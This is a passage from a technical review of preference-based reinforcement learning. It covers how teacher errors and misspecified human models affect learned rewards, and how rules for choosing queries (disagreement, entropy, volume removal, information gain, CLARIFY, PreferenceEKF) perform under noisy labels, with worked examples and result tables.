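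Müller and Kudenko limit the harm from wrong labels by using the labels to learn a potential Φ, a rough measure of how promising a state is. They add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task's own reward whenever the robot moves from state s to state s′. Over an episode these terms cancel except at the start and the end, so they can speed up or slow down learning but cannot change which policy is best. Directly adding a reward learned in the style of *RL-VLM-F* led to worse policies on three of the five tasks in their main comparison. The potential-based version learned the door-opening task even when they made every label wrong. But this method needs a separate, trustworthy signal of success, and people often turn to preference learning because they lack one.

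### Fitting the wrong model of the teacher

A learner that knows how its teacher errs can sometimes do better than it would with a perfect teacher. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) showed this in *Human irrationality* by simulating people who each had one bias, such as short-sightedness or excessive optimism, and calculating how much probability an ideal learner would put on each person's true reward. The simulated people demonstrated a task rather than comparing options, so the results apply to comparisons only by analogy.

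In one experiment, short-sighted planning made a simulated driver worse at driving but made its reward easier to infer. The driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much speed mattered. When it planned seven steps ahead, it merged into traffic in much the same way under every reward, so the learner discovered almost nothing. The learner's log loss was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for guessing at random among the four. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, it would overtake by leaving the road if speed mattered enough. The log loss fell to 0.690, about what the learner would get by narrowing the four rewards down to two.

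This depends on the learner modeling the bias. Chan and colleagues also tested a learner that assumed every person was Boltzmann-rational, meaning noisy but unbiased, which is the Bradley-Terry model's counterpart for actions. This learner sometimes did worse than one that ignored the demonstrations. In a grid world, for example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because the large one is beyond their planning horizon, and the learner infers that the small reward is nearly as valuable. A roughly correct model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. Learners that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than the Boltzmann learner, as did learners that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness.

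Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a slightly wrong model of the person can, in the worst case, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Their proof constructs a person who behaves exactly as the learner assumes, except at the actions in the dataset. When actions are continuous, changing the probabilities in tiny regions around a few points barely alters the person's overall behaviour but completely changes which reward best explains the data. A comparison has only two or three possible answers, so this construction does not carry over directly to preference learning.

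Their more encouraging theorem assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward's parameters θ. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. Then the expected squared error in θ is at most

(2 / c) · (average KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed model),

where c measures how strong the concavity is. Better models of people therefore give a better guarantee on the reward.

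For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by 2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)), where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ\* the assumed and real discounts. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discounts of 0.99 and 0.9, the bound is 720, which is far too large to be a useful guarantee. Their experiments are more reassuring. In a lunar landing game, they trained a policy to imitate ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The error in the inferred reward fell as they moved the learner's assumed model from near-optimal play towards this human policy.

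B-Pref's Myopic teacher gives more weight to later steps when it judges a clip. Suppose a walking step earns 1, a fast step earns 2 and a stumble earns 0.4. Each clip has two steps, and the teacher gives the earlier step half weight. To this teacher, a fast step followed by a stumble is worth 1.4, a stumble followed by a fast step is worth 2.2, and two walking steps are worth 1.5. The teacher therefore prefers walking when the stumble comes last, but not when the stumble comes first. An oracle would reject walking both times, because walking's true total is 2 and each of the other clips totals 2.4. If the learner ignores the teacher's weighting and simply adds up the rewards, the two labels conflict, because the order of the steps doesn't change the total.

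A learner that scores clips by their unweighted total reward cannot fit both of Myopic's answers. If the robot alternates between fast steps and stumbles, and clips start at either point equally often, the labels split evenly and the learner rates this gait exactly as good as walking. This loses some information but does not steer the robot away from the gait. That may be why Myopic usually does little harm on the walking tasks, where the movements repeat and the program cuts clips at arbitrary points.

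If the stumble is instead a fall that always ends the clip, the learner only sees the fall after the fast movement. Every label then favours walking, and the learner wrongly concludes that walking is better.

A learner that used the correct weights could account for both answers. It could also infer from them that a fast step is worth more than a stumble, because the teacher's preference changes when the fast step comes last. It could not infer this from the oracle's answers, which are the same in both orders.

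## How a robot chooses which pairs to show

How much a robot can learn from an answer depends on the pair as well as the teacher. If the reward network already gives one segment a 99% chance of being preferred, a label that agrees barely changes the network. A choice between two segments gives at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin flip, and most choices give much less. With a budget of 500 or 1,000 queries, asking about random pairs looks wasteful.

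Finding the best possible sequence of questions is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for large problems. Query selection rules instead score candidate pairs using the labels collected so far and pick the highest-scoring ones, without accounting for how these questions will affect later ones.

### The six rules in B-Pref

Lee and colleagues tested six rules with PEBBLE. Each rule chooses all of a session's queries at once, so on the walking tasks it may choose 200 pairs before the teacher answers any of them.

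Uniform sampling picks pairs at random from the robot's stored experience. The other five rules also draw pairs at random, but they draw more than they need and keep only some.

Disagreement uses the ensemble of reward networks. Each network i predicts a probability pᵢ that the teacher prefers the first segment, and a pair's score is the variance of these predictions:

disagreement = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

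Here n is the number of networks and p̄ is their average prediction. If three networks predict 90%, 50% and 10%, the variance is 0.11. If all three predict 50%, it is zero.

Entropy uses the prediction p of a single network:

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of the network's prediction is 1 bit when it gives one option a 50% chance of being preferred, 0.29 bits at 95% and 0.08 bits at 99%. A rule that picks the pairs with the highest entropy therefore picks those in which the network gives both options nearly equal total rewards.

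Coverage chooses a varied set of pairs without using the predictions. The program joins the states of both segments in a pair into one long list of numbers and treats the list as a point in space. It then chooses points so that no candidate is far from its nearest chosen point. The same two segments in the opposite order make a different point, so the program could count one comparison as two. Lee and colleagues think this happens too rarely to matter.

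The two hybrid rules first keep the pairs with the highest disagreement or entropy, then use coverage to choose a varied subset of them. The second step is meant to avoid redundant questions. The 100 most uncertain pairs might all show the same kind of stumble, in which case the robot could predict most of the remaining labels from the first few.

### Uncertainty that an answer cannot reduce

A robot may be unsure how the teacher will answer because it does not know what the teacher wants, in which case the answer helps. It may also be unsure because the teacher finds the two segments about equally good. The answer then does not help, because even someone who knew the true reward could not predict it.

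Suppose the robot has narrowed the reward down to two equally likely hypotheses. On query 1, one hypothesis predicts a 95% chance that the teacher will pick the left clip, and the other predicts 5%. On query 2, both predict 50%. The average prediction is 50% for both queries, so they tie on entropy, at 1 bit each. But an answer to query 1 raises the probability of one hypothesis to 95%, while an answer to query 2 leaves both at 50%.

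Disagreement does separate the two queries, with a variance of 0.20 for query 1 and zero for query 2. Measuring it requires several hypotheses, because a single network that predicts 50% may either lack data or have correctly learned that the segments are equally good.

### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proposed choosing the question that eliminates the most volume from the space of possible rewards. In tests on simulated driving, their program constructed new pairs of trajectories that obeyed the car's dynamics, rather than picking from stored clips. It learned faster than versions that chose questions at random or did not construct new pairs.

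Stanford ILIAD's *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), from a robotics lab, writes the rule in a form equivalent to

maximise over queries: min{ E[1 − P(left | ω)], E[1 − P(right | ω)] }

where ω is a candidate reward and E averages over the robot's current beliefs. Each candidate has a weight. When the teacher answers, the program multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that answer. The weight lost is the volume removed, and the formula scores a query by whichever answer would remove less.

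In the example, both hypotheses start with a weight of 0.5. If the teacher picks the left clip on query 1, the weights become 0.475 and 0.025. With query 2 instead, they become 0.25 and 0.25. Both queries remove half of the total weight, so they get the same score, even though the robot learns nothing from query 2 because it reduces both weights equally.

With two clips, the score is the smaller of p̄ and 1 − p̄. This score and the entropy of the average prediction both depend only on how close that prediction is to 50%, so the two rules rank every set of pairs identically.

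In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove that a query that pairs a clip with itself gets the highest possible score under volume removal. They think the method works in practice only because the search for a good query usually stops at some other local optimum, which may be more informative.

Even when the clips differ, they can be too similar for a person to compare. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be the user's favourite, so the robot asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A perfect answer would rule out half the range, but a person could not tell the two movements apart and would have to guess.

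Greedy volume removal is guaranteed to remove nearly as much volume as the best sequence of questions. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that this guarantee is little evidence of learning, because it applies to the weights before the program rescales them to sum to 1. A robot that showed a pair of identical clips ten times would cut the total weight to about a thousandth and still learn nothing about the reward.

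### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues' alternative is to choose the query whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward the most. For a query Q with answer q, the score is

information gain = H(q | Q) − E_ω[ H(q | ω, Q) ]

The first term, the entropy of the average prediction, measures how unsure the robot is about the answer. The second, the average entropy of the answer if the reward were known, measures how unsure the teacher would be. Subtracting the second term from the first leaves only the uncertainty that an answer can reduce.

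On query 1, the answer has an entropy of 0.29 bits under each hypothesis, so the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. On query 2, the entropy under each hypothesis is 1 bit, so the gain is zero. A pair of identical clips also scores zero, the lowest possible score. The formula doesn't need a separate term for easiness, because a pair that the teacher would find hard under every hypothesis already has a large second term.

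If the teacher flips 20% of answers at random, the probabilities of a "left" answer to query 1 under the two hypotheses become 77% and 23%, because 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. The answer has an entropy of 0.78 bits under each hypothesis, so the query provides only 0.22 bits of information. A program that doesn't model the flips still scores the query at 0.71 bits. After one answer, it also gives the favoured hypothesis a probability of 95% instead of the correct 77%, so it is likely to move on to other questions too soon.

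Flips can even change which of two queries is better. The table adds two queries and shows the scores under each rule. The percentages are the two hypotheses' predictions for the left clip.

| Rule | Query 1 (95%, 5%) | Query 2 (50%, 50%) | Query 3 (75%, 25%) | Query 4 (45%, 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.20 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.048 |
| Entropy of the average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Volume removal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
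| Information gain | 0.71 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Information gain, 20% flips | 0.22 | 0 | 0.066 | 0.057 |

Without flips, query 4 has a higher information gain than query 3, although its predictions are closer together. If the teacher picks the left clip on query 4, the hypothesis that predicted 1% is almost certainly wrong. With 20% flips, the teacher would give that answer fairly often even if the hypothesis were true. The answer therefore no longer rules out that hypothesis, and query 3 becomes the better question.

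Information gain is therefore only as reliable as the teacher model used to compute it, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. Their standard model is Bradley-Terry. They also test a version in which the teacher can answer "about equal", with a parameter δ for the smallest difference a person notices. At δ = 1, the simulated teacher gives this answer for two equally good clips 46% of the time.

The robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues prove that if each question has a cost, in units comparable to bits, the robot should stop when no remaining question has an information gain above its cost. At a cost of 0.3 bits, query 1 is worth asking if the teacher never flips an answer but not if the flip rate is 20%. A robot that underestimates the teacher's error rate may therefore keep asking for too long.

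The 2019 paper also claimed a guarantee for choosing greedily by information gain. The 2020 article says there is no such guarantee, because the proof would need a stronger property than information gain has. With information gain, some answers can make a later question more valuable.

### Testing whether the questions are easy

Bıyık and colleagues first compared volume removal and information gain on four simulated tasks, with 100 simulated users per task. Information gain learned the users' rewards faster on all four. Users gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers with information gain, depending on the task, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 with volume removal. But information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did. The simulated users answered by the same formula that the program used to predict their answers, which is the most favourable case for the method.

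The user study involved 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 people on a reaching task with a physical Fetch robot, a single arm on a mobile base. Participants first ranked the task's features, described in plain language, to encourage them to be consistent. Each person then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by each rule, without knowing which rule had chosen each one. There was no "about equal" option.

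After every question, participants rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two options apart. They found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced more pairs that they could not tell apart, a difference that was statistically significant for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005) but not for the Fetch robot.

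At the end of the two simulated tasks, participants saw two trajectories, one optimised for the reward learned from each rule. They rated their agreement with the statement that trajectory A, the one from information gain, matched their preferences better than trajectory B. On average they agreed (p < 0.05). This is the most important result, because easy questions are of little use if the robot learns the wrong reward from them. It is also the least secure, because people tend to agree with statements and this one always favoured information gain.

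The study is good evidence that the questions volume removal chooses are hard for people to answer. It is weaker evidence for information gain in general, because it included no randomly chosen pairs, which are often easy to tell apart.

### Linear rewards and neural rewards

Volume removal and information gain both average over possible rewards, so the program needs a probability distribution over rewards that it can sample from. The studies by Sadigh, Bıyık and their colleagues make this manageable by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features:

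R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, Φ(ξ) its list of features and ω the list of weights. The driving task has four features, so its reward function is defined by four numbers: the weights on the car's position in its lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from another car. After each answer, the program updates the probability of each possible ω, as in the example with two hypotheses. It can then draw 100 samples of ω and average over them to score a query.

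Constructing new trajectories is still slow. Stanford ILIAD reports an average of 79 to 189 seconds per query, depending on the task, when the program generates queries one at a time. Generating ten at once cut this to about 4 to 6 seconds per query. The lab's best method for keeping a batch varied repeatedly finds the two most similar queries and drops the less informative one. In Bıyık and colleagues' study with the Fetch robot, participants waited about 45 seconds for each question, and several complained. Scoring a fixed pool of pairs avoids the search for new trajectories. *Asking Easy Questions* used a pool of 500,000.

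A linear reward requires someone to choose the features. If a passenger cares about smooth braking and no feature measures it, no set of weights can express that preference, and better questions do not help. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses a Gaussian process as a compromise between a weighted sum and a neural network. It is more flexible than a weighted sum and still provides a measure of its own uncertainty.

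A neural reward network needs no hand-picked features, but each network in B-Pref has well over 100,000 weights, too many to compute the probability of every possible setting. Instead, a program can treat each network in an ensemble as one sample from the distribution over settings. It could compute information gain from these samples too. If three networks predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that the teacher will prefer the first option in a pair, the information gain from asking about that pair is 0.35 bits.

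Three networks are a very small sample, though, and they all learn from the same labels. The spread of their predictions depends partly on their random starting weights, and may not reflect how much uncertainty remains after learning from the labels. If all three make the same confident mistake about some behaviour, their disagreement there is zero, so it won't lead the program to choose the pair that would expose the mistake.

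### Tracking uncertainty in 200 dimensions

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a way to draw as many samples of a neural reward as needed without training a separate network for each. The method, PreferenceEKF, relies on evidence that useful settings of a network's weights lie in a much smaller space than the full weight space. It works in four steps.

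1. The program trains a reward network on eight labelled pairs and records its weights at intervals as they change.
2. From 200 of these snapshots, it extracts the directions in which the weights moved. Any position along these directions, given by a list z of 200 numbers, corresponds to a full set of weights θ = A·z + θ\*, where θ\* is the last snapshot and the matrix A contains the directions.
3. The program represents its beliefs about z as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. After each answer, it updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Here the label is the measurement, and the gap between the label and the predicted probability determines how far the estimate moves.
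4. It draws 100 samples of z, converts each into a full reward network, and uses their predictions to find the pair with the highest information gain.

The reward networks in the main experiments have several thousand weights. For a network with 5,000 weights, the filter would need a table of 25 million entries to record how uncertainty about each weight relates to uncertainty about every other. With 200 numbers, the table has only 40,000 entries.

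Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 sets of recorded behaviour, including simulated walking robots and a robotic hand twirling a pen. The robot could ask 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs. The scripted teacher followed the Bradley-Terry model with β = 7 on rescaled rewards, and got roughly 5% to 15% of labels wrong. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out labels better than an ensemble of five networks and took about a fifth of the time. It was faster partly because it updates on only the newest answer, while the ensemble retrains on all the labels after every question.

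In Zhou and Biyik's experiment, how the robot learned from each answer mattered more than how it chose the questions. They scored each method by the area under its learning curve. Choosing questions by information gain instead of at random raised the ensemble's score by 0.12 (p < 0.001), but raised PreferenceEKF's by only 0.01, which could easily be chance (p = 0.077). When both methods used information gain, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, so even with random questions it would have scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble using information gain.

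Choosing questions by disagreement or entropy instead of information gain gave PreferenceEKF no improvement over random questions. Policies trained on the rewards from the different methods performed about equally well, even though some methods made better predictions.

The filter also needs an assumption about label errors. Zhou and Biyik set its noise allowance to match an error rate of about 7%, which was reasonable for their scripted teacher. They found that performance was sensitive to all the noise settings. If the allowance is too small, the filter makes large updates and overfits to the first few answers. A less reliable teacher would presumably need a larger allowance.

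With crowd-sourced human labels, none of the five methods tested did better when it chose its questions than when it asked at random. Zhou and Biyik suspect the annotators had conflicting preferences. If half prefer a fast gait and half a careful one, the best description of their answers has two peaks, but the filter's bell curve has only one.

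## Active querying with teachers who make mistakes

A robot that asks about the pairs it is least sure of may be choosing the ones its teacher finds hardest to compare. If the reward network predicts nearly equal total rewards for two segments, they may be about equally good, and many teachers then guess, declare a tie or refuse to answer. A rule meant to reduce the number of queries could therefore use many of them on pairs that the teacher labels wrongly.

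### The argument that active querying concentrates errors

The argument has four steps:

1. A rule that looks for uncertainty picks pairs with nearly equal predicted totals.
2. Those pairs usually have nearly equal true totals as well.
3. Teachers make most of their mistakes, and most of their refusals, on such pairs.
4. The extra mistakes make the learned reward worse than one learned from random pairs.

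Entropy sampling fits step 1 by definition. Disagreement sampling fits it loosely, because confident networks can disagree. For example, if three networks give one option a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, two of them confidently predict opposite winners.

Step 2 depends on how much the network has learned. Early in training, a prediction of 50% may only reflect a lack of training, and the pair might be a good walk and a fall, which any teacher can judge. Even so, disagreement sampling seems to favour close pairs. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a scripted teacher that gives no answer when the true totals are close. On Hammer, the teacher answered 13% of the queries chosen by disagreement, compared with 50% for a baseline with the same kind of reward network that doesn't select by disagreement. On Walker, the figures were 16% and 36%.

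Step 3 holds only for some teachers. Suppose the true totals differ by 0.5 in half of all pairs and by 5 in the other half. Stoc gets 38% of the close pairs and 0.7% of the others wrong, so its error rate is 19% on random queries but 38% if the robot asks only about close pairs. Mistake's error rate is 10% in both cases. Myopic probably makes more errors on close pairs, since discounting the early steps can more easily reverse a small gap.

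People seem more like Stoc. When Mu and colleagues labelled clips themselves, they answered more often and more accurately as the gap in true reward grew. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) expect a similar pattern when people classify words and images, with the least certainty near the boundary between two classes.

The last step is the weakest. Mistakes on pairs with close total rewards often do little damage, and the two segments in such a pair can look quite different. For example, a fast, wobbly gait and a slow, steady one might earn the same reward, and comparing them shows how the teacher trades speed against steadiness. Comparing a good walk with a fall would get a more reliable answer but show nothing about that trade-off.

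### B-Pref's experiment on Quadruped

Lee and colleagues compared their selection rules by training PEBBLE on Quadruped with 1,000 and 2,000 queries, ten times each. Disagreement and entropy sampling did best. Coverage sampling did no better than random selection and took longer to run. The paper describes one overall ranking, not a separate one for each teacher, so readers can learn little from the ranking alone about how the rules perform under any particular kind of error.

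Lee and colleagues also counted how often the Equal teacher declared a tie, with a budget of 2,000 queries. The uncertainty-based rules drew more ties than the others, as the argument implies, but the robot earned higher returns under those rules. Lee and colleagues attribute the higher returns to the large amount of information that uncertain pairs give the reward network.

A tie can be informative. For a tie label, the slope of the loss is p − 0.5, where p is the network's prediction. If the network predicted 90%, the slope is 0.4 and the tie corrects it. At 50% the slope is zero, so the network learns nothing. Disagreement sampling picks pairs on which the networks' predictions differ, so a tie corrects at least some of them. Entropy sampling picks pairs with predictions near 50%, where a tie barely changes the network, so its good results probably came from the queries that got a definite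 answer.

Mu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Disagreement sampling beat their baseline on all nine tasks, even though the teacher answered fewer of its queries. On Hammer, the budget of 1,000 queries appears to include refusals. If so, disagreement sampling collected about 127 usable labels, compared with the baseline's 503. The arm succeeded 15% of the time with disagreement sampling and 0.1% with the baseline.

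Both results, though, concern teachers that abstain on close pairs and never pick the worse segment. Mu and colleagues didn't test a teacher that guesses instead of abstaining, but if theirs had guessed, about 44% of the labels on Hammer would have been wrong with disagreement sampling and 25% with the baseline.

B-Pref's main comparison of teachers also used disagreement sampling throughout. Stoc may therefore have received harder pairs than it would have under random selection, which could account for some of the harm that Lee and colleagues found from Stoc.

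### Errors placed where the robot is unsure

Margin noise, one of the error types in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, reverses the labels on the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps, so it looks like the worst case for the argument. On Cheetah, with 40% of labels wrong, it stopped the robot from learning at all. It did less harm on the other two walking tasks. The table shows average returns over five runs.

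| Task and kind of error | 10% wrong | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, uniform flips | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Walker, margin noise | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |
| Quadruped, uniform flips | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |
| Quadruped, margin noise | 460 | 340 | 195 | 120 |

The standard deviations range from 25 to 270, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Concentrated errors were clearly worse than scattered ones on one of the three tasks.

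Margin noise is also harsher than anything active querying is likely to cause. It reverses every label in the uncertain group, whereas a teacher who guessed would get half of them right. Because it selects pairs using the network's predictions, it also reverses labels on easy pairs that the network hasn't learned about yet. The robot needs those labels most, and a person would rarely get them wrong.

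### A simulation in which noise favoured active querying

In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) simulated users trying settings on an assistive robot, such as a powered exoskeleton. For each query, the user tries a new setting for about two minutes and compares it with the previous one. The robot has to learn both how the settings affect outcomes, such as the energy the user spends, and how much the user values each outcome.

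One study compared three rules for choosing queries on 30 simulated users. Random selection needed 958 queries to bring the error in predicted preferences down to 10%, information gain needed 563, and Boundary Lookahead, the study's own rule, needed 413. Boundary Lookahead considers a set of settings that the user might find either better or worse than the last one. It then picks the query that should most reduce the uncertainty about that whole set.

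With more noise, the rules needed more queries, but the relative advantage of both active rules over random selection grew. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the concentration argument, and it depends on how Park and Collins modelled the errors and the learner.

In the simulation, a user's answer is wrong 24% of the time when the true rewards differ by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rate falls to 8% at a gap of 0.04 and 0.2% at 0.08. No answers are flipped at random regardless of the gap, so a robot can get reliable answers by asking about larger gaps. The learner also assumes that close comparisons are noisy and estimates how noisy they are from the answers. Selecting questions by information gain can then avoid those whose answers would be nearly random, while random selection keeps asking them. Entropy sampling doesn't account for this noise, so it might not have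 benefited in the same way.

A teacher like Mistake could give wrong answers even on pairs with large gaps, and this learner would treat those answers as strong evidence. Park and Collins's noise also includes jitter in the robot's movements and errors in the measured outcomes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of wrong answers.

Choosing queries by information gain took more queries than choosing them at random when there were many outcomes to learn about, although Boundary Lookahead still needed the fewest. Park and Collins have not yet tested these methods on people.

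### Choosing questions the teacher can answer

CLARIFY uses the teacher's refusals to predict which pairs the teacher will be able to judge. It uses only recorded behaviour and chooses queries as follows.

1. A network converts each segment into a list of 16 numbers, which serves as a position in space. Training moves two segments apart if the teacher chose between them and closer together if it refused. It also groups preferred segments with one another, and rejected ones likewise.
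2. The program draws candidate pairs and mostly keeps those at distances where the teacher has tended to answer.
3. Of these, it asks about the pairs on which its reward networks disagree most.

The scripted teacher gives no label when the two segments' total rewards differ by less than a fixed fraction of an average segment's reward. This is closer to B-Pref's Equal test with the tied pairs discarded, although Mu and colleagues call it skipping. They set the fraction to 0.5 and 0.7, while B-Pref uses 0.1, so their teacher leaves far more pairs unlabeled than Equal would mark as tied.

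The table compares CLARIFY with disagreement sampling at a fraction of 0.5. Walker's results are returns and the others are success rates.

| Task | Queries answered, disagreement | Queries answered, CLARIFY | Result, disagreement | Result, CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial Turn | 32% | 76% | 57% | 78% |
| Hammer | 13% | 63% | 15% | 27% |
| Sweep Into | 26% | 69% | 61% | 68% |
| Walker | 16% | 47% | 646 | 796 |

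CLARIFY did better on all nine tasks at this setting and on eight of nine at 0.7. But choosing only the pairs most likely to get an answer cut the success rate from 78% to 61% on Dial Turn and from 68% to 49% on Sweep Into, probably because the chosen pairs were too similar.

Mu and colleagues also tried both methods on Walker with human labels, using 100 queries per run and three runs per method. People answered 63% of CLARIFY's queries, and 87% of those answers agreed with the true reward. They answered 53% of the queries chosen by disagreement, and 67% of those answers agreed with the true reward. The robot's return was 421 with CLARIFY and 266 with disagreement.

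A third of the answers under disagreement sampling were therefore wrong. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that an active rule can lead people to make mistakes, but it is weak. The labellers were the paper's own authors, who worked from instructions that listed the terms of the true reward in order of priority, and the study included no comparison with random queries.

### Choosing questions about what the robot does now

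Active querying can also work poorly for a reason unrelated to the teacher. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that common selection rules often pick segments unlike the current policy's behavior. The teacher's answers about these segments may improve the reward network overall but do little to help the robot improve on what it currently does.

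Hu and colleagues first showed, in a simple task where the robot crosses a square to reach a goal and may ask only eight questions, that both random and disagreement sampling often chose segments from places the robot no longer visited. They instead draw random pairs from only the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. This change alone considerably improved PEBBLE's results on Walker and Cheetah. Drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the robot's whole history made performance worse.

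Their full method also trains the policy more often on recent experience and makes 20 shortened copies of each labelled pair. With 100 queries on Walker, it averaged a return of 803, compared with 389 for PEBBLE. With 1,000 queries on Quadruped, it averaged 670, compared with 491 for PEBBLE, but both had standard deviations of about 300.

Hu and colleagues support the idea with an error bound. If the learned reward is wrong by at most δ on average over the states and actions that the policy visits, and the critic adds an error of at most α, the estimated values are wrong on average by at most

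δ / (1 − γ) + α,

where γ is the discount on future rewards. Reward errors elsewhere don't appear in the formula. However, the bound covers only how well the robot judges its current policy. To find a better one, it also needs some idea of what unfamiliar behaviour would earn.

Relevant questions may be harder to answer. Two recent segments come from nearly the same policy, so their total rewards are likely to be closer than those of an early segment and a late one. An oracle would still rank them correctly, but Stoc would make more mistakes and Equal would declare more ties. Hu and colleagues used an oracle in their main tests, so those tests don't show how much of the benefit would remain with these teachers.

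### Asking again

A robot could deal with unreliable answers by repeating its questions, though none of these papers tests that. New pairs are a better use of the query budget if the network can average over similar pairs. With a budget of 1,000 queries and a 10% flip rate, asking about 1,000 different pairs is worth about 640 perfect labels, by the earlier 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule. Asking about 333 pairs three times each and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to 2.8%, but is worth only about 297 perfect labels.

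Repeating a few questions could still be useful for measuring the teacher's errors. If each answer has a 10% chance of being flipped, two answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time, so repeating 100 questions gives a rough estimate of the flip rate. Several methods for correcting or filtering labels need that rate. Repeats could also help distinguish Stoc from Mistake, because Stoc's answers differ mostly on close pairs.

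Information gain can also favour repeating a query. Query 1 from the previous section, on which two reward functions predict 95% and 5%, has an information gain of 0.22 bits if the teacher flips 20% of answers. Asking it again adds 0.16 bits.

### Who pays for a skipped question

A teacher that must answer every query will sometimes guess. Letting it skip keeps those guesses out of the data, but the benefit depends on whether skipped queries still count toward the query budget. B-Pref doesn't replace skipped queries, and CLARIFY's algorithm appears to count them too, but it also uses the skipped pairs to help train the network that positions the segments.

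A comparison that counted only answered queries would hide the time a person spends on skipped ones. At the answer rates Mu and colleagues found on Hammer, the robot would need about 7,900 queries to get 1,000 answers with disagreement sampling, and about 1,600 with CLARIFY. At four seconds per query, that would take a person nearly nine hours with disagreement sampling and less than two with CLARIFY.

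Counting a person's time would be fairer than counting questions. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues choose the type of question expected to provide the most bits of information per second. In their word task, people took about 4.4 seconds to label one word, 6.5 to pick and label one of four, and 17.3 to rank four. To reach 75% accuracy, a simulated annotator needed 1,310 labels (about 95 minutes), 468 picks (51 minutes) or 191 rankings (55 minutes), so ranking needed the fewest questions but picking took the least time. Their time estimates depend only on the type of question and the number of words, so they don't show whether close comparisons take people longer.

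### Choosing whom to ask

When several teachers are available, the robot can also choose which one to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) gives each teacher its own β and picks the one whose answer should be most informative. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) also estimates β instead of assuming the robot knows it, and weighs the value of an answer against its cost. Its case study is on vaccine testing rather than robotics.

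A teacher who makes mistakes can sometimes give the robot more information than one who doesn't. Suppose the robot knows that segment A is better than B, but not whether the gap is 1 or 3. An oracle would choose A in both cases, so the robot would learn nothing from its answer. Stoc would choose A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% if it is 3, so its answer would give the robot about 0.07 bits of information. If the robot instead knows that the gap is 3 but not which segment is better, an oracle's answer gives it 1 bit and Stoc's gives it 0.72.

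The best teacher therefore depends on the question, which is a reason to choose both together. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* picks questions at random but suggests that existing query selection rules would be easy to add.

### Combinations these papers do not test

B-Pref compares selection rules only on Quadruped, so it doesn't show how they rank on Walker or the arm tasks when the teacher errs. CLARIFY's scripted teacher refuses to compare close pairs and never gives a wrong answer. Park and Collins's users make mistakes, but their answers are never flipped at random. The study of margin noise varies the errors while keeping the selection rule fixed. None of these papers tests a selection rule against errors that depend on how similar two segments look, even though a robot using an uncertainty-based rule might often ask about similar-looking pairs.

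A few more runs would test the concentration argument directly. Researchers could train the same robot with random, disagreement and CLARIFY's queries, using Stoc and Mistake as teachers, and report the final return and the share of labels that an oracle would reject for each combination. If disagreement sampling drew more wrong labels from Stoc but still led to a better robot, as it did with ties, it would be worth using even though it concentrates errors.

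## When a wrong reward is learned and when it is caught

A robot can learn a wrong reward even from a teacher who never makes a mistake. The reward network may predict the teacher's answers on new pairs almost perfectly and still produce bad behaviour once the robot optimises it, a failure known as reward misidentification. Researchers usually test a reward network on labels held out from training. This test misses the failure because the held-out labels describe the same kind of behaviour as the training labels, while the optimised policy behaves differently.

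### High accuracy and low success

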